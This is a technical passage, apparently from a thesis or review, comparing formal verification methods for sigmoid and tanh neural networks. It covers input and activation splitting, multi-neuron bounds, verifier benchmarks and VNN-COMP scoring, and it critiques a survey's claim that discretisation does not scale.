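According to Chevalier and colleagues, GenBaB fixes its lines for sigmoids once it makes a split, without the tuning it applies to some other functions. They tuned the lines in their own method but tested them without any splitting. They used networks with random weights and four sigmoid layers of 5 to 1,000 neurons each, with five networks per size, and let every input range from −1 to 1. They took 300 tuning steps and compared their bound on the sum of the outputs with that of α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that tunes slopes. Such a test can rank relaxations by tightness on wide input regions, but it does not measure how many properties of trained networks a verifier would prove.

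Splitting is a form of discretisation. Each cut divides a neuron's input range into cells, as Pulina and Tacchella's boxes did, but the verifier makes a cut only where the current bound requires it. This matters when ε is small, because a neuron whose input stays within a short interval may need no cut.

The saving disappears if many neurons need cuts at the same time, because the combinations then multiply as they do with fixed pieces. A graphics processor can bound many of the resulting problems at once, but a thousandfold speed-up allows only about ten more neurons to be cut once each. To limit this growth, VeriNet first splits the neuron with the greatest estimated effect on the output. It also starts a gradient search from the solution of each linear problem. If the search finds a real counterexample, no further splitting is needed.

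Splitting the input takes little computation in one DeepPoly example. To prove that a network classifies an image correctly under every rotation up to some angle, Singh and colleagues split the range of angles into parts and bound the network separately for each. They split each part further to get tighter limits on the pixel values. Rotation has only one parameter, so making the parts ten times narrower multiplies the work by ten, even though rotating the image changes many pixels at once.

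### Bounding several neurons together

Even the tightest lines around individual neurons run into the convex relaxation barrier described earlier. The alternative is to bound sums and differences of several neurons' outputs jointly. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do this for a few selected neurons. In a group of d neurons, each can enter a joint bound with a plus sign, with a minus sign or not at all. Leaving out the cases with fewer than two neurons gives

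3ᵈ − 2d − 1

combinations, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Shmuel and Katz stop at three.

Each joint bound comes from splitting every neuron in a small group into pieces, bounding the neurons' combination for every choice of pieces, and keeping the weakest result. Because the splitting stays inside the group, it leaves one problem to solve afterwards instead of several. In a small example, the property requires an output of at least 0. DeepPoly's lower bound on the output is −0.15, so it narrowly fails to prove the property. Joint bounds on two ReLU neurons raise the lower bound to 0.1, which proves it.

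Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, and tested it on digit classifiers with a limit of 235 minutes per query. One classifier combined sigmoid neurons with leaky ReLU, a version of ReLU that slopes slightly on the left instead of being flat. Of 36 queries on that network, Marabou solved:

| First bounding step | Solved, of 36 | Average time when solved |
|---|---|---|
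| DeepPoly alone | 18 | 19 s |
| DeepPoly plus joint bounds on a few neurons | 27 | 22 s |
| DeepPoly plus joint bounds on nearly all neurons | 18 | 50 s |

All 36 queries concern a single image at four radii from 0.02 to 0.08, presumably once for each of the nine wrong digits, so they are weak evidence about sigmoid networks in general. The solved queries took seconds and the limit was almost four hours, so a somewhat longer limit would probably not have solved many of the nine that remained. On another network, with multiplications and a softmax layer, joint bounds on nearly all neurons did better than the selective version, solving all 36 queries rather than 29, but took 120 times as long on average.

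### Solved instances by activation function

Developers usually choose the networks they test their own tools on. König's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), compares eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers from public collections and reports the results by activation function. Each verifier ran with its default settings for up to one hour per instance. In the main comparison, ε was 0.012, about three grey levels out of 255.

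The thesis covers six sigmoid and six tanh networks for each of two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Half have six layers of 500 neurons and half are convolutional. Four of each six were trained adversarially. With 100 images per network, each table entry is out of 600. Marabou does not support tanh networks.

| Verifier | Tanh, MNIST | Tanh, CIFAR-10 | Sigmoid, MNIST | Sigmoid, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
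| VeriNet | 556 | 0 | 581 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 319 | 497 | 306 | 538 |
| MN-BaB | 0 | 0 | 305 | 338 |
| Marabou | – | – | 0 | 0 |

"Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples, and the mix differs sharply between the two collections. VeriNet's MNIST results are mostly proofs, with 527 for tanh and 544 for sigmoid. On CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN solved 497 tanh instances, with 494 counterexamples and three proofs. Only α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB solved any sigmoid instances there, and together they produced 481 counterexamples and 66 proofs. The CIFAR-10 networks were not robust at that radius for most images, so a high number of solved instances is weak evidence of a tool's ability to prove safety.

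The MNIST results strongly suggest that sigmoid and tanh networks of a few thousand neurons can be verified. VeriNet took 55 seconds on average for the instances it solved. The solver iSAT answered only a third of the questions about smaller sigmoid networks, at a similar ε and with four hours for each question. The gap is large, but it does not measure the speed-up because the networks and training methods differ.

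On MNIST, VeriNet also solved 97% of the sigmoid instances and 93% of the tanh instances, compared with 72% of the ReLU instances. The activation function alone therefore does not determine how many instances are solved, but these results do not show that sigmoid is easier, because the ReLU set contains more varied and sometimes much larger networks.

Many of the zeros in the table probably reflect software problems. MN-BaB returned an error on every tanh instance. VeriNet ran through DNNV, which translates networks into each tool's input format. König finds that tools run this way often failed on CIFAR-10 networks because of the networks' structure or for undefined reasons. On the MNIST tanh networks, VeriNet solved at least 237 instances that α,β-CROWN did not, so those instances were not too hard for bounding methods in general.

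The results are similar over nine radii from ε = 0.004 to 0.04. On MNIST, VeriNet solved 4,307 of 5,400 tanh instances and 4,728 of 5,400 sigmoid instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 2,576 and 2,617. These are still small changes to an image, since even at ε = 0.04 a pixel can move by only about ten grey levels.

Verifiers sometimes disagree on an instance, and some do not return counterexamples by default. König counted such instances as robust, so its proof counts could include wrong "safe" answers.

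### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, runs all tools on rented machines of equal cost. Unlike König's tests, it lets teams choose their tool's settings. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in an extended track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Teams had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test sets.

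*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. α,β-CROWN, which uses GenBaB for curved activations, came first, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. VeriNet is not among the 13. The ranking adds up scores over all benchmarks, so it does not show how the tools did on sigmoid and tanh networks. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participants vote for it, which favours networks that most tools can handle. The time limits for a benchmark's instances can total at most six hours, for example 100 instances at 3.6 minutes each, which also favours problems that tools can settle quickly.

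A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer, such as a false "safe", loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. But a search can easily miss a violation, as the narrow bump discussed earlier shows, and if every tool misses it, a false "safe" earns full points.

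### Tests for false proofs

Rounding can make a bound wrong even if its formula is right. If a sigmoid neuron's input range is only 0.0001 wide, the line joining the ends of the curve is at most about 10⁻¹⁰ from the curve. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 0.7 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a rounded line can easily cross the curve. Singh and colleagues report that this happens often in DeepPoly when perturbations are small. DeepPoly detects such cases and uses the box instead. DeepZ and DeepPoly also round lower limits down and upper limits up throughout the calculation. Singh and colleagues point out that Reluplex does not protect against rounding errors in this way.

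Programming errors can also cause false proofs. ACT, a tool in the 2026 competition, looks for them by running the network on sample inputs and checking whether the values inside it lie within the verifier's bounds. If a programmer left out the last case of VeriNet's rule, the verifier would always use the tangent at the middle when the line joining the ends failed. For a sigmoid neuron with inputs from −1 to 1, this tangent gives an upper limit of 0.25 at x = −1, where the true output is 0.269. The tangent is too low at every negative input, so about half of random samples would expose the error. A rounding error of 10⁻⁸ would be much harder to catch.

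The competition has changed how it treats counterexamples whose output is very close to the limit. Suppose an output must not exceed 0.5 and its real maximum is 0.49995. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove this property, another could submit an input with output 0.49995 as a violation, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise tools that answered "safe".

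Ladner and colleagues concede that this is a compromise. They check counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the network, and that software also rounds. A counterexample very close to the limit could therefore be valid on one machine and invalid on another. Szász and colleagues exploited this same gap between the real-number function and the deployed program.

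## What surveys claim and what their citations tested

The verifiers in those benchmarks bound whole regions at once, so the benchmark results do not test the claim that discretisation fails on larger sigmoid and tanh networks. Meng and colleagues make that claim in one paragraph of their survey and support it with a short argument and two citations, but no experiment of their own.

### The argument

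Meng and colleagues present discretisation as a way to save work. Finding everything that a layer can output is computationally demanding, particularly if the layer has many neurons, whereas running the network on a finite set of inputs is simple. They point out that the chosen inputs may miss the extreme values of some layer, causing the verifier to miss a violation. This risk depends on how fine the grid is and whether each layer's computation is convex. They add that many networks are not convex, "particularly those that use sigmoid or tanh activation". They conclude that the approach "may" suffer from state-space explosion, but then state without qualification that it "therefore does not scale to larger neural network models".

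The step about convexity does not distinguish sigmoid and tanh networks from ReLU networks. ReLU neurons are convex, but ReLU networks usually are not, and the earlier three-neuron example showed that checking the two ends of an interval can miss a peak between them.

A lack of convexity does not cause an explosion by itself either. The bump function from earlier is a non-convex sigmoid network, but 279 equal cells were enough to prove a property of it because it has only one input.

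The claim also covers less than the word "discretisation" suggests. DLV is the only tool Meng and colleagues discuss under this heading. In their table of 39 works, they classify the grid method of Xiang and colleagues as layer-by-layer propagation, and Pulina and Tacchella's boxes as logical encodings. Their discretisation paragraph is therefore about running a network on selected points, not about covering the inputs with cells or cutting the activation curve into pieces.

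Elsewhere in the survey, Meng and colleagues give a separate limit for the boxes, saying that tools that pass a logical encoding to an SMT solver can handle only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. They cite Pulina and Tacchella's 2012 comparison of solvers, which did use S-shaped activations. It is better evidence about small sigmoid networks than either citation in the paragraph on discretisation, but Meng and colleagues attribute the limit to the solver.

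### Where "state-space explosion" comes from

The two citations are to AI² and ReluVal, both verifiers from 2018. In Meng and colleagues' own table, these two accept only ReLU networks, while 16 of the 39 works accept sigmoid networks and 13 accept tanh.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues) uses the phrase "state space explosion" for the number of images an exhaustive check would have to cover, not for DLV. Its example is an image of a handwritten 8 in which 84 pixels are brighter than 0.915 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the property is that brightening any of these pixels by any amount leaves the classification unchanged. With pixel values stored as 64-bit numbers, there are more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ such images, so running the network on all of them is infeasible. With 8-bit pixels, there would be at most 22 values for each pixel, or about 10¹¹³ images, which is still far too many.

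AI² then lists DLV, Reluplex and Pulina and Tacchella's tool as methods that avoid this explosion by turning the network into a formula for a solver. It criticises all three because solvers do not scale to larger networks, such as convolutional ones, which involve many intermediate computations. So in AI², exhaustive testing causes the explosion and solvers fail to scale. Meng and colleagues link the two problems with "therefore" and attribute both to discretisation.

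Gehr and colleagues do object specifically to DLV, writing that it is unclear how anyone could obtain the minimal manipulations on which its guarantee depends. The objection is good, but it concerns whether a "safe" verdict is justified and would apply to a network of any size.

The AI² experiments used networks with ReLU and max-pooling layers (a max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of several values). The fully connected networks have 60 to 1,800 neurons, and the largest convolutional network has 53,000. The experiments compared AI² only with Reluplex. On a digit classifier with six layers of 200 neurons, AI² proved 57 of 60 robustness properties and Reluplex proved 3, with a limit of one hour per property. This shows that bounding a region can prove more properties than exact case analysis in the same time on ReLU networks. The experiments did not test DLV or any sigmoid or tanh network.

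AI² also does some cutting. It encloses all the perturbed images in one shape, of the kind DeepZ later used, and pushes this shape through the layers. If a ReLU neuron's input can have either sign, AI² cuts the shape in two and treats each part separately. The number of parts could double at every such neuron, so AI² merges them whenever they exceed a chosen limit. On the digit classifier with 1,800 neurons, AI² proved 11 of 60 properties with plain boxes, 43 with a single tilted shape, and a few more when allowed up to 64 shapes. Changing the shape therefore helped far more than cutting it.

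### A cited tool that cuts the inputs into cells

ReluVal is an odd citation for the failure of discretisation, because its main loop divides the input region into cells. The tool, described in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bounds are too loose, it halves the range of one input and tries again on each half. In the paper's small example, a network's output must not exceed 20. Box bounds over the whole region give an upper limit of 22, but halving the range of one of the two inputs lowers it to 20, which proves the property.

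They mention DLV only briefly, as a solver-based method that offers "weaker guarantees", and did not run it. They also attribute non-convexity to activation functions "like ReLU", whereas Meng and colleagues emphasise sigmoid and tanh.

Their proof that splitting eventually works is more relevant. Let w be the width of the input region, L a Lipschitz constant for the bounding calculation, and N the number of equal parts into which each input range is cut. Then the estimated output range is too wide by at most

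2L·w / N

The proof covers ReLU, and Wang and colleagues say it extends easily to sigmoid and tanh, which also increase and have a bounded slope. If so, the paper Meng and colleagues cite contains an argument that dividing the inputs into enough cells does work for S-shaped activations.

The printed formulas are misleading about how many cells are needed. Wang and colleagues describe the region as split into N pieces, and their expression for the refined bound combines N cells. The first cell takes the first part of every input range, the second takes the second part of every range, and so on. These cells lie along the diagonal of the region and leave the rest uncovered. Covering the whole region takes Nᵈ cells for d inputs, so making the excess ten times smaller with five inputs takes 100,000 times as many cells, not ten times as many.

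To map exactly where an aircraft network violates a property, ReluVal in one experiment divided the range of a single input, the distance to the intruder, into 262,144 parts and kept the other four inputs fixed. A uniform grid that fine over two inputs would have about 7 × 10¹⁰ cells.

Proving properties takes far fewer cells when the bounds are good. ReluVal keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs, as later tools do. Wang and colleagues report that this nearly halved the average depth of splitting and cut the running time by 99.99%, compared with box bounds and plain splitting. Nearly halving the depth can save that much time because the number of cells can double with each level of splitting. For the property that limits the score of "do nothing" for a distant, slow intruder, ReluVal finished all 45 aircraft networks in about four hours, while Reluplex had not finished after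 five days. FANNet+, which searches along lines through the same region, timed out on all 45.

Wang and colleagues also tried a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons, in which all 784 pixels could vary. ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe when each pixel could change by 1 (presumably one grey level out of 255), and 721 when it could change by 2. For larger changes, the share proved safe fell quickly towards zero and more runs timed out. Splitting helps little with so many inputs, as the earlier cell counts showed.

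These results support a narrower claim than the survey makes, namely that splitting inputs is practical with five inputs but not with hundreds, at least on ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues left sigmoid and tanh to future work.

The Verisig paper's comparison with Gurobi, which Meng and colleagues do not cite, is a closer test than either citation. It varied the size of sigmoid networks while cutting each sigmoid into about 100 pieces, and it showed exponential growth with depth. But Meng and colleagues put that kind of discretisation under another heading, and the result comes from one solver on one very small input region.

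### A survey that reports the opposite

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, first posted in 2018, gives a much more favourable account of DLV. Two of DLV's four authors, Xiaowei Huang and Min Wu, helped write it. It describes DLV's complexity as high but its reach as extending to state-of-the-art networks such as VGG16. It classes DLV as a method that can work with large networks, in contrast to approaches that stop at a few thousand hidden neurons.

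This does not contradict Meng and colleagues if "scales" refers to different tasks. A search that varies ten neurons by up to one step either way has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, points to check, whether the network has a thousand parameters or 138 million. The user decides how many neurons to vary and can stop the search at any time. In that sense DLV works with VGG16, and the street-sign experiments support the statement.

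Proving that a whole region is safe is a different task. VGG16 takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each image has 150,528 input values. Allowing only two options for each value gives about 10⁴⁵³¹³ images. DLV's search of a hidden layer left more than 99% of the neurons untouched, so it did not cover the region. If "scale" means producing such a proof, Meng and colleagues are right, but their claim would also hold for a ReLU network.

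Huang, Wu and their co-authors note in their survey that the relevant measure of size is the number of hidden neurons for Reluplex and the number of inputs for DeepGO.

The same survey covers Wicker and colleagues' tool in both its verification and testing chapters. As the testing chapter describes it, the tool divides the input space into boxes and runs one test in each. According to the survey, this becomes an exhaustive search with a provable guarantee if the boxes are small enough for the network's Lipschitz constant. With larger boxes, it is a test suite. No experiment on VGG16 came near the required box size.

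### Which disagreements are only verbal

Part of the apparent conflict over DLV comes from the words "sound" and "complete". It helps to ask instead whether a violation that DLV reports is real and whether its "safe" verdict rules out violations.

| Source | Is a reported violation real? | Is a "safe" verdict right? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (the DLV paper) | Yes ("sound") | If the steps are minimal ("complete") |
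| Liu and colleagues | Yes ("complete") | If the steps are minimal ("sound") |
| *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness* | Not discussed | Yes, with no condition attached |
| Meng and colleagues | No guarantee ("complete") | Depends on the grid and on convexity ("sound") |

The first two rows differ only in vocabulary. Meng and colleagues appear to disagree with both about the first question, but this is probably a slip. By their own definition, an incomplete verifier raises false alarms. DLV discards any violation that does not correspond to an actual image, so anyone can confirm its alarms by running the network. Meng and colleagues instead describe missed violations, which by their definition are a failure of soundness. They also use such terms inconsistently elsewhere, calling a spurious counterexample a "false negative" in their introduction to model checking and a "false positive"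 two sections later.

The third row differs in substance. That survey says DLV is guaranteed to find a misclassification if one exists, but the DLV paper proves this only for minimal steps. The survey adds that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee minimality, citing later work by Wicker, Wu and their colleagues. This is true, but the steps must then be so small that the cell count is again exponential, as derived earlier.

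Meng and colleagues' remark about completeness would better suit a grid of cells such as MaxSens, which can fail to prove a true property.
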